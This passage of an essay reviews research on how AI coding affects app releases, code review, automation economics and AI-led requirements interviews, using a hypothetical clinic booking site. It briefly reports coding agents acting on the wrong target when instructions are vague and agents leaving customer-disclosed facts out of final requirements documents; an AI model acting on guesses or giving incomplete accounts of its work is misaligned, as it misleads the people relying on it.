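A program can also be released and then ignored. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly records from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, and found that new releases accelerated on all of them except SourceForge. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month up to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New releases on Google Play had been falling for years, but they recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000.

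The researchers then totaled the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by installs for Android and Chrome and by ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish installs. This comparison covers only these three marketplaces, though the paper's abstract mentions four. The totals for Apple and Android were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, while the Chrome total continued an earlier decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18 to 31 percent.

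Supporters of the bottleneck argument will probably say that developers can now build anything but don't know what to build. The rival explanation is that people have limited time and attention for new apps. If they try about the same number each month regardless of how many appear, total use will stay flat even when every new app is well chosen. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish poor quality from scarce attention with their data.

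They do claim to rule out another possibility, that people have switched to new apps that suit them better without using more apps in total. Their reason is that a growing share of new apps reaches almost nobody. This seems too strong. The share of Apple apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but the number of such apps would still rise if monthly releases grew by more than half. Releases had at least doubled by April 2026, though the share may have fallen further by then. Probably more new apps than before found some audience, and the average audience was smaller. That fits crowding somewhat better than a flood of bad ideas, which would leave the successful apps with as many users as ever.

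When code is easier to write, different people publish apps, too. A parent who builds a chore chart for their family might put it in the App Store without caring whether strangers find it. It would count among the apps with fewer than ten ratings, even though the parent understood the stakeholders well from living with them. Demirer and colleagues also suggest that AI may attract projects with less market value to begin with.

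An app store could separate these explanations better than totals can by picking some new apps at random and showing them near the top of its search results. If people installed the apps and kept using them, the problem was a lack of attention. If they deleted them a week later, the apps weren't what people wanted, and better elicitation might have helped.

For now, the marketplace data give premise 3 only weak support. They are also of little use for judging commissioned software, where someone wants the program before anybody writes it. The clinic, for example, doesn't have to find its booking site in a store. If the firm got the requirements wrong, we would see receptionists working around the site or patients going back to the phone.

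### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm put no limit on spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

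The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among developers whose use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and had doubled after about nine months. With stricter controls for firm-wide changes, AI use at April 2026 levels raised output by a smaller factor, 1.46.

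The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

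The number of pull requests at the firm grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The firm handled this partly with more human review but mostly with automated reviewers, which covered more pull requests than human reviewers did soon after the order to double output.

| Out of every 100 pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
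|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 68 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 21 |
| An automated reviewer checked it | 19 | 84 |

People reviewed more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed roughly 211 of those 310, compared with 89 of the earlier 100, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

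Pull requests that people reviewed carefully began to take longer to finish. Before the surge, nine out of ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time limit rose to a peak of nearly 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

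All this makes review the best-documented bottleneck after coding. The firm still doubled its output, because managers could decide how much human review a change needed, and they accepted less. The usual warning signs did not appear. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change was flat or slightly lower, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues say the measures rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one.

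The case partly supports the idea that AI moves into whatever work becomes the bottleneck, since the firm gave most of its extra reviewing to software within months. But code reviewers work from the code and the tests, which software can also read. The records don't show whether the firm would also use software to handle a disagreement between doctors and receptionists.

### What developers say about it

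Two small qualitative studies describe how practitioners experience the review queue, and both come slightly closer to the subject of requirements. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners chosen from 50 computer science alumni who had answered a survey. An engineering manager said that writing code now took very little effort, with "the bottleneck clearly moving to review". A software architect estimated that checking a program AI had written in one go took three to four times as long as generating it.

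The teams responded by spreading the checking over several stages, which Stolze and Strässle call layered supervision. They documented their unwritten conventions so that the AI system would follow them, and turned recurring review comments into automatic rules that block faulty changes. People then concentrated on whether the design made sense and whether anybody could still explain it. One team had learned that it needed this supervision after AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review and it had to throw a feature away and start again.

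The architect also estimated that "two thirds of the time go into specification refinement". This is the closest any of these studies comes to a figure for work before coding, but it is weak support for premise 3 because it is one person's guess about one small team with an unusually tidy codebase. Refining a specification for an AI system also isn't the same as finding out what people need, since an architect can spend all day making instructions more precise without speaking to a client. Weak instructions do more damage now, though, because, as the architect pointed out, an experienced engineer would object to them and a language model would not.

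Stolze and Strässle acknowledge the other limits: the sample came from one alumni network, one researcher coded the interviews, and one of the five interviewees is also a co-author.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a single project. Weber used an AI assistant to build an exam-grading system and wrote none of the code by hand. The system suggests a score for each answer, and the teacher accepts or changes it. The first version took three working days, and Weber used it to grade a real exam with 27 students. She was the developer, the user and the grading expert, so she could judge each result immediately. Even so, the paper reports that judging results held the project back more than writing code did.

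One of their examples is directly about requirements. Weber asked for a report that students could look at when they came to discuss their grades, and specified a checkbox for each criterion. The assistant built what she specified, and the code passed its tests. Once she saw the report, she realised that students needed a readable explanation instead. Two revisions, each taking minutes, fixed the problem. Weber, the programmer, was in the position of Brooks's client who doesn't know what he wants, and Brooks's remedy of quick prototypes worked very well.

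Fast iteration worked partly because there was nobody else to ask. At the clinic, each new version would need a receptionist with a free half-hour, and perhaps another meeting with six doctors. Weber and colleagues accept that fast iteration may help less when other people have to judge the result. They argue that their project is a hard test of the claim that evaluation becomes scarce, because evaluation was about as easy as it can be and still limited progress.

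This point about evaluation is fair in general, but several of the failures they describe were technical. A web browser refused to show a document preview. A limit on output length cut off the language model's answer. In the worst case, changes to one exam appeared in another, and several hundred passing tests had missed it. Someone had to look at the screen to find these problems, but didn't have to negotiate with anyone. The authors also chose incidents that had changed their process or slipped past the tests, so it isn't surprising that their account emphasizes evaluation.

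### The work before the first commit

Premise 3 is that the steps left after coding are mainly stakeholder work and hold most of the commercial value. The field data show bottlenecks in review and release, which are largely technical, and a possible one in user adoption, which has more than one explanation. Neither of the two large studies measured revenue or what customers would pay, so they can't show where the value lies. They also can't rule out requirements as the bottleneck, because their measurements begin too late.

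In the study by He and colleagues, for instance, timing starts at the first commit. Suppose the clinic's manager first writes to the software firm on 1 March, everyone agrees on 60 percent on 12 April, the first commit follows on 14 April and the site goes live on 25 April. The project took eight weeks, but measured from the first commit it took eleven days. If agents then cut those eleven days to three, the recorded time would fall sharply, but the clinic would hardly notice the difference.

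A direct test needs the dates of the first request and of the agreed specification, for projects before and after a firm adopts coding agents. Some of this information is on GitHub, where developers often describe a task and discuss its requirements in a dated entry called an issue. A researcher could measure the time from the opening of an issue to the first commit, but that would miss whatever happened before somebody opened the issue. A company's own records of customer requests would be better, but He and colleagues didn't have the firm's issue tracker.

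It would be good evidence for premise 3 if a firm with plenty of spare coding capacity started projects late because nobody had agreed on what to build, then delivered sooner after hiring more analysts. Long waits before coding wouldn't be enough evidence on their own, because a request can also wait for months when no programmer is free, and faster coding should shorten that kind of wait.

Another useful measure is the share of finished features that people don't use. Many web services can count how many customers have opened a feature three months after its release. If developers now build the wrong things faster, the unused share should rise once a firm adopts agents. But it could also rise for a good reason. When a feature takes an afternoon to build, a firm can sensibly release five, keep the one customers like and delete the rest, as Weber did with her checkboxes. A researcher would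 also have to count the features customers do use and the hours people spent choosing what to build. If the number of useful features grew as fast as the code, there would be little left for better requirements work to fix.

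## Would the remaining work go to people or to AI?

Requirements work becomes more valuable as code becomes easier to produce, if the two are complements. As a rough estimate, in a CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, an extra hour of human effort adds about two and a half times as much output when code is unlimited as when code and human effort are equally scarce. An analyst who is still interviewing the clinic's receptionists now holds up an agent that could otherwise start coding at once, so the firm gains more from each hour of her time.

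Premise 4 is about who will do this work, and the work's higher value doesn't show who will do it. The formula counts only human effort because the economists who fitted it assumed that people carry out the later steps. The same work would be worth just as much to the firm if an AI system could do it.

Economists usually assume that firms choose whichever is cheaper. In the version that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use, a firm gives a task to a machine when

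ψ_k / r ≥ ψ_l / w

Here ψ_k (psi) is how much of the task a machine gets through in an hour and r is its hourly rent, while ψ_l and w are the worker's hourly output and wage. The value of the task doesn't appear in the rule. Suppose an analyst charges $1,600 to settle the requirements for a booking site, and an AI system that does it equally well costs $2,500, including someone to supervise it. The firm will hire the analyst whether good requirements are worth $3,000 or $30,000 to it. Value can still affect the choice indirectly, by raising pay. If every software firm wants analysts and there are too few, the analyst's fee might double to $3,200, and the AI system would then be cheaper without having improved.

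When people and machines cost the same, a firm gains nothing by switching. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is preliminary and relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in each period, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". It suggests that extending automation to new tasks brings large gains over decades, but an individual firm near the break-even point has little reason to hurry.

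### Why automating one task can protect another

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) makes the best-known recent argument that the remaining work stays with people. The economist Michael Kremer named the O-ring model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task ruins the whole product. For example, a booking site with flawless code but the wrong rules is of little use to a clinic.

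In the model that Imas describes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

For example, suppose a worker has one hour for two tasks, coding and requirements. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. The worker does best by spending half an hour on each, which gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now the firm rents a coding machine with a quality of only 0.3. The machine codes worse than the worker did, but the worker can now spend the whole hour on requirements and reach a quality of 1 there. Output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Gans and Goldfarb call this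 the focus mechanism.

If the firm also replaces the worker on requirements, output becomes 0.3 times the new machine's quality, so output rises only if that quality exceeds 1. Before the firm automated coding, a requirements machine would have raised output at any quality above 0.25, because the worker could have spent the whole hour coding. After coding is automated, a requirements machine must therefore be four times as good to raise output.

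The same reasoning works for longer jobs. If a worker divides time equally among n tasks and a machine takes over k of them, output rises when the machine's quality is more than

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

times the quality the worker achieved on those tasks. With two tasks and one machine, this comes to a half. With ten tasks and one machine, it is 0.39, so quite a poor machine can be worth having. But once machines do nine of the ten, the worker puts all the time into the last task and does it ten times as well as before.

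This depends on extra time being useful, and the receptionists may tell an analyst everything she needs to know in one morning. If requirements quality stayed at 0.5 however long the worker spent, automating coding with the 0.3 machine would cut output from 0.25 to 0.15, and a requirements machine would need to beat only 0.5. The focus mechanism probably matters more for persuading six doctors to give up control of their diaries, which takes patience, than for listing the fields on a booking form.

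### How wages lower the bar

So far the example has left out the cost of the worker. Suppose a site of quality 1 sells for $1,000, the worker costs $100 for the hour, and each machine rents for $10.

| Who does the work | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker does both tasks | $250 | $100 | $150 |
| AI codes, the worker does requirements | $300 | $110 | $190 |
| AI does both, with requirements quality 0.7 | $210 | $20 | $190 |

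At a quality of 0.7, the firm makes the same profit with or without the worker, so the wage lowers the threshold for replacing the worker from 1 to 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1, the full-AI site is worse, but the firm saves more in wages than it loses in sales. At a wage of $200, the threshold falls to about 0.37.

The focus mechanism can also weaken its own effect by raising wages. Automating coding raised profit by $40. If rival employers bid for the worker until the whole gain goes into the wage, the worker's hour costs $140, and the bar AI must clear to take over the remaining work drops to 0.57. Gans and Goldfarb show that labour income can rise under partial automation, but higher pay also gives the firm a stronger reason to automate what is left.

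Imas makes a similar point about the last task in a job. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If the workers still have 19 other tasks, the firm has to keep paying them, but if the automated task was the only one they had left, the firm saves the whole wage bill. Imas therefore expects jobs with few tasks, such as driving a truck, to disappear sooner than jobs with many, such as management consulting. This gives stakeholder work some protection, because it combines interviewing, noticing what people leave out, negotiating and following up after release. A firm that could automate only the interviews would still need somebody for the other three.

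That protection could end suddenly. Suppose the machines in the example improve at coding and requirements together, with the wage at $100. The firm automates coding when the machines' quality passes 0.26 but keeps the worker until it passes 0.9. Between those points, anyone watching the firm would conclude that requirements work was safe. A reader commenting under Imas's article warns white-collar workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans is more cautious in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, saying the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

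Even without full automation, the work may move to different people. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that AI can lead firms to redraw jobs without automating anything, by reducing the context lost when people pass work to each other. With an AI system that records everything the receptionists said, one person could run the interviews and direct the coding agent, where the firm used to need an analyst and a programmer.

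Learning on the job can also delay automation and then speed it up. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that it can't. For example, someone who has built three booking systems probably asks front-desk staff better questions about what they need from a new one. Automating the first few of these related tasks therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds more because nobody needs the practice any longer. If coding and requirements are linked in this way, a firm gets the full benefit of automated coding only when it automates requirements as well.

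### What happens when compute keeps growing

Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about the Gans and Goldfarb paper, concludes that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion for the long run. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, starts from two premises:

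1. Computers can do every kind of work that people do, each at some finite cost in computing power, or compute. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence.
2. The supply of compute grows without limit.

He then divides all work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work also grows forever or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and an extra unit keeps a limited value.

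Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. Suppose only people settled requirements, and this work were a bottleneck. Because the number of people is limited, the amount of requirements work would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else. By the definition of a bottleneck, an extra unit of requirements work would then become more and more valuable. A computer could supply that unit with a finite amount of compute, so it would eventually be worthwhile to move some compute there. This holds even if computers are very inefficient at requirements, as long as enough compute can make up for it.

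### Doesn't comparative advantage keep people in the job?

The obvious objection to AI moving into requirements work is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. If AI is relatively better at code and people are relatively better at requirements, it seems that AI should code and people should handle requirements, however good AI gets.

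Suppose each website needs one unit of code and one unit of requirements work. A hundred analysts each do one unit of requirements work a year and don't code. An AI system uses 1 unit of compute for each unit of code and 50 for each unit of requirements work, so the analysts have a large comparative advantage in requirements.

| Compute available | Websites if AI only codes | Websites if AI does both | AI's share of requirements work |
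|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 19,706 | 99.5% |

If AI had 10,000 units of compute and could only write code, 9,900 units would sit idle. The analysts still do requirements, because that is where they save the most compute. Comparative advantage correctly predicts what the *people* will do, but it doesn't keep AI out of the same work. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example predicts only that at least one of the two countries specialises. A country with enough resources makes both goods, just as AI with enough compute does both coding and requirements.

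All hundred analysts still have jobs at every level of compute, and each earns the value of the 50 units of compute she saves. But their combined share of total income falls from 33 percent with 10,000 units of compute to 0.5 percent with a million. Premise 4 requires only that firms give this work to AI, and they can do that while still employing every analyst.

### Is stakeholder work a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense?

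Restrepo gives energy, science, logistics and decision making as illustrative examples of possible bottlenecks, and design, customer support, hospitality and the work of judges as illustrative examples of possible supplementary work. Stakeholder work could fit either list. Choosing 60 percent for the clinic's online slots is decision making, but interviewing receptionists is much like customer support, and settling a dispute between them and the doctors is somewhat like judging.

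In a software project, requirements are a bottleneck if everyone else is waiting for them, but in Restrepo's model they are a bottleneck only if the whole economy would eventually stop growing without more of them. An economy could perhaps grow for centuries on energy and science while the number of carefully negotiated booking sites stayed the same. In that case, his theorem wouldn't require AI to do requirements work.

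It wouldn't rule it out either. He assumes AI can already do supplementary work. People keep that work in his model only while their wages are lower than the cost of the compute that would replace them, because the compute has better uses. If interviewing a receptionist needs only a modest amount of compute, which seems likely for a conversation, AI may take over much of it whichever list it belongs on.

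The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) dispute Restrepo's premises in *Discussion*, their published reply. They argue that some work has value because a human does it. Their example is sport, since few people would pay to watch compute win a race. Restrepo's answer is that enough compute can overcome any shortfall, as with an AI therapist who is always available and knows the patient perfectly. That may work for therapy, but negotiation can be different. The doctors might accept a 60 percent rule because the manager sat down with them and took responsibility for it, and more compute wouldn't let them hold an AI system to account. How often this matters is an empirical question.

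Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. But they report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They also accept that Restrepo's main results would hold even if AI could do only some kinds of work, as long as those were enough to keep output growing.

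Their strongest point is that cost may delay automation. They cite an estimate that, even if automation costs halve every year, people will remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision can already do. General-purpose language models spread their development costs over many more kinds of work than vision systems do, so I would not apply the estimate directly to interviews.

Restrepo distinguishes two routes to full automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If AI's ability is the limit, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and the wages of people with no other task to move to drop at once, because their high pay came from being the only ones who could do it. Stakeholder work probably resembles the second case more, since the doubts about AI at the clinic's front desk concern its skill rather than the cost of compute.

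### Do workers train their own replacement?

Restrepo takes AI's ability as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, try to explain where it comes from. In their model, every task produces data as a by-product, whether a person or a machine does it, and AI learns from the data. The productivity of AI at task i is

f_i × D_i^η

where D_i is all the data from that task so far, f_i measures how useful the data is, and η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to more data diminish. Firms give a task to AI once this makes it cheaper than labour. Tasks with little data come late, because AI is still bad at them when it has already taken over the others.

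Whether AI eventually takes over requirements work depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if AI learns each task only from that task's own data, it eventually does almost everything when σ is at most 1/η. Since η is below 1, this covers every case in which tasks are complements. When the economy can't do without requirements work, people have to keep doing it, and each project adds to the data AI can learn from, so labour, as Farboodi and colleagues put it, "trains its own replacement". When tasks are easy to substitute, firms can instead put their machines into the data-rich tasks, which then get even more data, and automation can stop partway.

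Here, complementarity ensures that the last task left to people generates the data that AI needs. This is nearly the reverse of the usual reading, as in the O-ring model, where complementarity protects the people who do that task.

However, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, in proportion to t^(−η/(1 − η)), where t is time. With η = 0.2, the value Farboodi and colleagues use in their illustrations, the exponent is −0.25, so the share that remains after 10 years takes another 150 years to halve. With η = 0.5, halving takes only another 10 years. These figures leave out growth in the number of machines, which would speed up the decline.

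The model's assumption about data fits coding much better than stakeholder work. A coding agent leaves behind files, test results and a record of every change. The clinic's receptionists hold back a third of the appointments, a practice they have never written down. An interview with them produces no data unless somebody records it. A rise in missed appointments would show that the analyst asked the wrong questions, but it would appear only three months after release. The clinic may also refuse to let the software firm share recordings with an AI company.

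Farboodi and colleagues also find that if data from each task helps with other tasks, directly or through a chain of related ones, AI eventually does almost everything, whatever the value of σ. Skill at coding might carry over to writing specifications, and from there to asking good questions, though they say computer scientists still dispute how far such transfer goes. They also find that, when tasks are complements, firms put too little capital into data-poor tasks early on, because each firm ignores the benefit its data brings to everyone else. Competition may therefore push AI into stakeholder work more slowly than would be best for total output.

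### Why neighbouring steps matter

A step can also go to AI because of its place in the workflow. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work that consists of steps in a fixed order. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final result. This saves time but gives the AI more chances to fail, and after a failure it has to restart the whole chain.

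Their example has three steps, here called A, B and C. The figures are in units of the worker's time, and those in the AI column include repeated attempts.

| Step | Cost if a person does it | Cost if AI does it alone | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 26.3 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 11.7 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4.4 | 90% |

If each task is assigned separately, A and B should go to a person and C to AI, at a total cost of 35.4 units. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the end result, each check costs 4 units and an attempt succeeds 26 percent of the time, so the expected cost is 15.6. AI therefore does B, even though it usually fails at it, because stopping for a person to do B would lose the savings on A.

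Demirer, Horton and colleagues also looked for this pattern in records of how people use Anthropic's models. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. The customer-support firm that gave most of its extra code review to software fits this pattern, since review comes directly after coding. Neighbouring steps may share other features that suit AI, such as good digital records, so the evidence is consistent with chaining but doesn't prove it.

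For the clinic, a chain would mean that an agent interviews the receptionists, writes the specification and builds the site, and a person checks only the finished site. That person may not notice that the site ignores the slots the receptionists hold back, because they weren't at the interviews. Failed attempts also use up other people's time. If B were an interview that took 8 units of the receptionists' time on every attempt, the three-step chain would take 46.8 units, and leaving B to a person would take 43.4. In the paper's own example, a data scientist's workflow, a person defines the business question at the start and presents the findings at the end, while AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts the report.

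### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model holds fixed.

| Model | AI's ability at the last task | What changes over time | Who does the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans and Goldfarb | Fixed, and possibly poor | Nothing | A person, unless the saved wage outweighs the lost quality |
| Restrepo | Sufficient, at a finite cost in compute | Compute | Mostly AI if the task is a bottleneck, with people alongside |
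| Farboodi and colleagues | Grows with data from the task | Data | AI in the end if tasks are complements, but late |
| Demirer, Horton and colleagues | A fixed chance of success | Nothing | AI if its neighbours suit AI and checking is cheap |

A small firm that builds a booking site for one clinic at a time is close to the O-ring model. It cares a great deal about the quality of that site, and one good analyst can give the clinic her full attention. A firm that wants to sell to 2,000 clinics is closer to Restrepo's model. At 20 hours of requirements work per clinic, it needs 40,000 hours, so it may accept an agent that does the job somewhat worse than an analyst but can work with every clinic in the same week. Even with access to the same AI system, the first firm could be right to choose the analyst and the second to choose the agent.

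Restrepo's result depends on a limited number of workers, which is reasonable for a whole economy in the long run. But over five or ten years, programmers with less code to write could learn to run interviews and settle disputes. If enough of them did, an analyst would still charge about $1,600 per site, and firms wouldn't choose the $2,500 AI system until it got cheaper or better.

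## Can AI find out what stakeholders need and settle their conflicts?

The comparison between a $1,600 analyst and a $2,500 AI system assumed that both settle requirements equally well. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested AI on much of this work, though they studied asking questions far more than getting people to agree.

### What a written request leaves out

People know a lot about their work that they never put into words. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, and the receptionists' habit of holding back a third of the appointments is an example. If the software firm emailed them asking for their requirements, they probably wouldn't mention it, because to them it's routine. A good interviewer asks a receptionist to go through her last five calls, and asks why she did anything the booking screen doesn't require.

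| The manager's request | What the front desk adds |
|---|---|
| Patients can book any free appointment | A third of the free appointments are for people who fall ill overnight |
| Every appointment lasts ten minutes | Patients who need an interpreter get twenty |
| Patients can cancel online | When someone cancels, the receptionists ring the next person on a list taped to the desk |
| Patients choose their doctor | One doctor leaves early on Thursdays, and only the receptionists know |

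The manager who writes the request and pays for the site never answers the phone, and so doesn't know what the request is missing. Needs also change during the project. The receptionists may ask for an online waiting list only after they watch a prototype give a cancelled appointment to whoever clicks first.

Human interviewers miss a lot too. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), an analyst checked 30 questions from recorded interviews for common mistakes and judged that 21 failed to draw out tacit knowledge and all 30 failed to look for alternatives. An AI interviewer could therefore miss a lot and still do as well as the person it replaces.

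### Do coding agents ask before they build?

Agents can ask only about gaps they notice, and even then they don't always ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on vague instructions for operating software systems, using 69 kinds of task based on real incidents. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Hints about how much damage a mistake could do had little effect.

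Asking questions helps a great deal when somebody tells the agent to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and instructions to clarify the critical details. It questions a simulated client, which is another model with access to the full requirements, and then builds the software without further help. The agent succeeds only if the software passes every test.

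| Share of tasks passed | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements upfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 67% | not tested |

GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest of the nine models, scored 71 percent with full requirements, slightly better than the 67 percent that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, scored when it had to ask for them. With only 100 tasks, that difference could easily be chance, but missing information seems to lower scores by about as much as the gap between the best model and the worst.

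Agents probably guess better than the 5 and 6 percent figures suggest. The tests expect software to take inputs and return outputs in an agreed form, so a sensible program can fail because the agent had no way to learn the form. Li and colleagues also make the agent finish asking questions before it starts building. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 31 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange, when an agent in this test might already be writing code.

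Agents also have to make sense of the answers. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 341 vague requests for games, small apps and websites, with simulated users based on recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. Expert users needed only a short exchange, but with vague users the models kept asking and learned little. New information often came in later rounds, when users changed their requirements. The models that asked the most effective questions didn't always write the best requirements documents. A receptionist knows her own job well, but she would probably resemble the vague users when talking about software.

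### AI as the interviewer

In one of the experiments closest to the clinic, *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o, an old model, interview 33 people who played the owner of a ski resort or of a hair salon that wanted software for appointments and staff schedules. With a prompt of only three sentences, the chatbot got 61 percent of the requirements in full and another 13 percent in part. Reviewers noticed about as many mistakes in its interviews as in 18 earlier ones by students with some training.

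The people playing the owners were mostly computer science students who had just read a description of their role, so they had no long-held habits for an interviewer to uncover. When the chatbot asked one of them to go through a booking step by step, the participant was unsure and asked for help, so the chatbot described a booking itself. This keeps the conversation moving, but the requirements may then reflect the booking site the chatbot described instead of the one the client had in mind.

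GPT-4o was also good at writing single questions. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* compared its questions with those of an analyst with three years of industry experience. Both had been told which mistake to avoid. Raters preferred the model's question in 68 percent of 128 pairs, but they saw only one exchange at a time, and nobody asked the interviewee the questions to see which drew the better answer.

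Newer models scored much lower on a harder test. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 websites, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32 percent of the unstated requirements. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns, having uncovered 8 percent, while GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and uncovered 13 percent. The models found almost none of the client's preferences about visual style.

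By November 2026, scores on another test were far higher. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, based the test on a real four-month project in which an engineer built a system that turns questions in everyday language into database queries. They listed 17 requirements from the project's records and had fifteen models question a simulated version of the customer. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 82 percent of the requirements missing from the opening request, using an average of five or six rounds of questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, recovered 42 to 49 percent.

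The 8 and 82 percent scores for two versions of Opus come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the model improved. Liu and colleagues let agents ask several questions in one turn. Many of their requirements also concern things that experienced engineers know to ask about, such as hardware, data permissions and response times. No general checklist includes the colours a particular client likes, or the fact that these receptionists keep appointments back. Models have probably improved a lot at interviewing, but nobody has run the early-2026 and late-2026 models through the same test.

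Across all fifteen models, agents missed or misstated 40 percent of the requirements. In nearly a third of those cases, the customer had disclosed the fact but the agent left it out of the final document. One run of Grok 4.7 recovered 82 percent of the facts but missed the response-time limits, which were crucial to the project. A second pass over the transcript should catch many of these omissions.

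The other missed requirements never came up in conversation, and a more detailed request did not reliably help. The Claude models drew out 54 percent of 14 hidden facts when the request was most detailed and 71 percent when it was vaguest, perhaps because a detailed request looks complete. These figures are rough, since human checkers agreed with only 71 percent of the AI judge's decisions about what an agent had recovered. No human engineer took the same test. The answer key is what one person learned during a long project, so 82 percent after six rounds is impressive if the simulated customer is realistic.

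AI can also look for needs in past conversations. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) used a language model to infer unstated requirements from industry interview transcripts. Domain experts thought that about 75 percent of these could usefully automate something or save time. This is some evidence that AI can find tacit needs, but it doesn't show how many the model missed.

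Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, found that users rated a model's requirements as better aligned with what they wanted than a human expert's, though they tended to assume that the better ones were the expert's. The model's requirements cost 0.06 percent as much. At that rate, work that costs $1,600 from an analyst would cost about a dollar from a model, so nearly all of the hypothetical $2,500 would have to be spent on supervision.

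### Are simulated clients like real ones?

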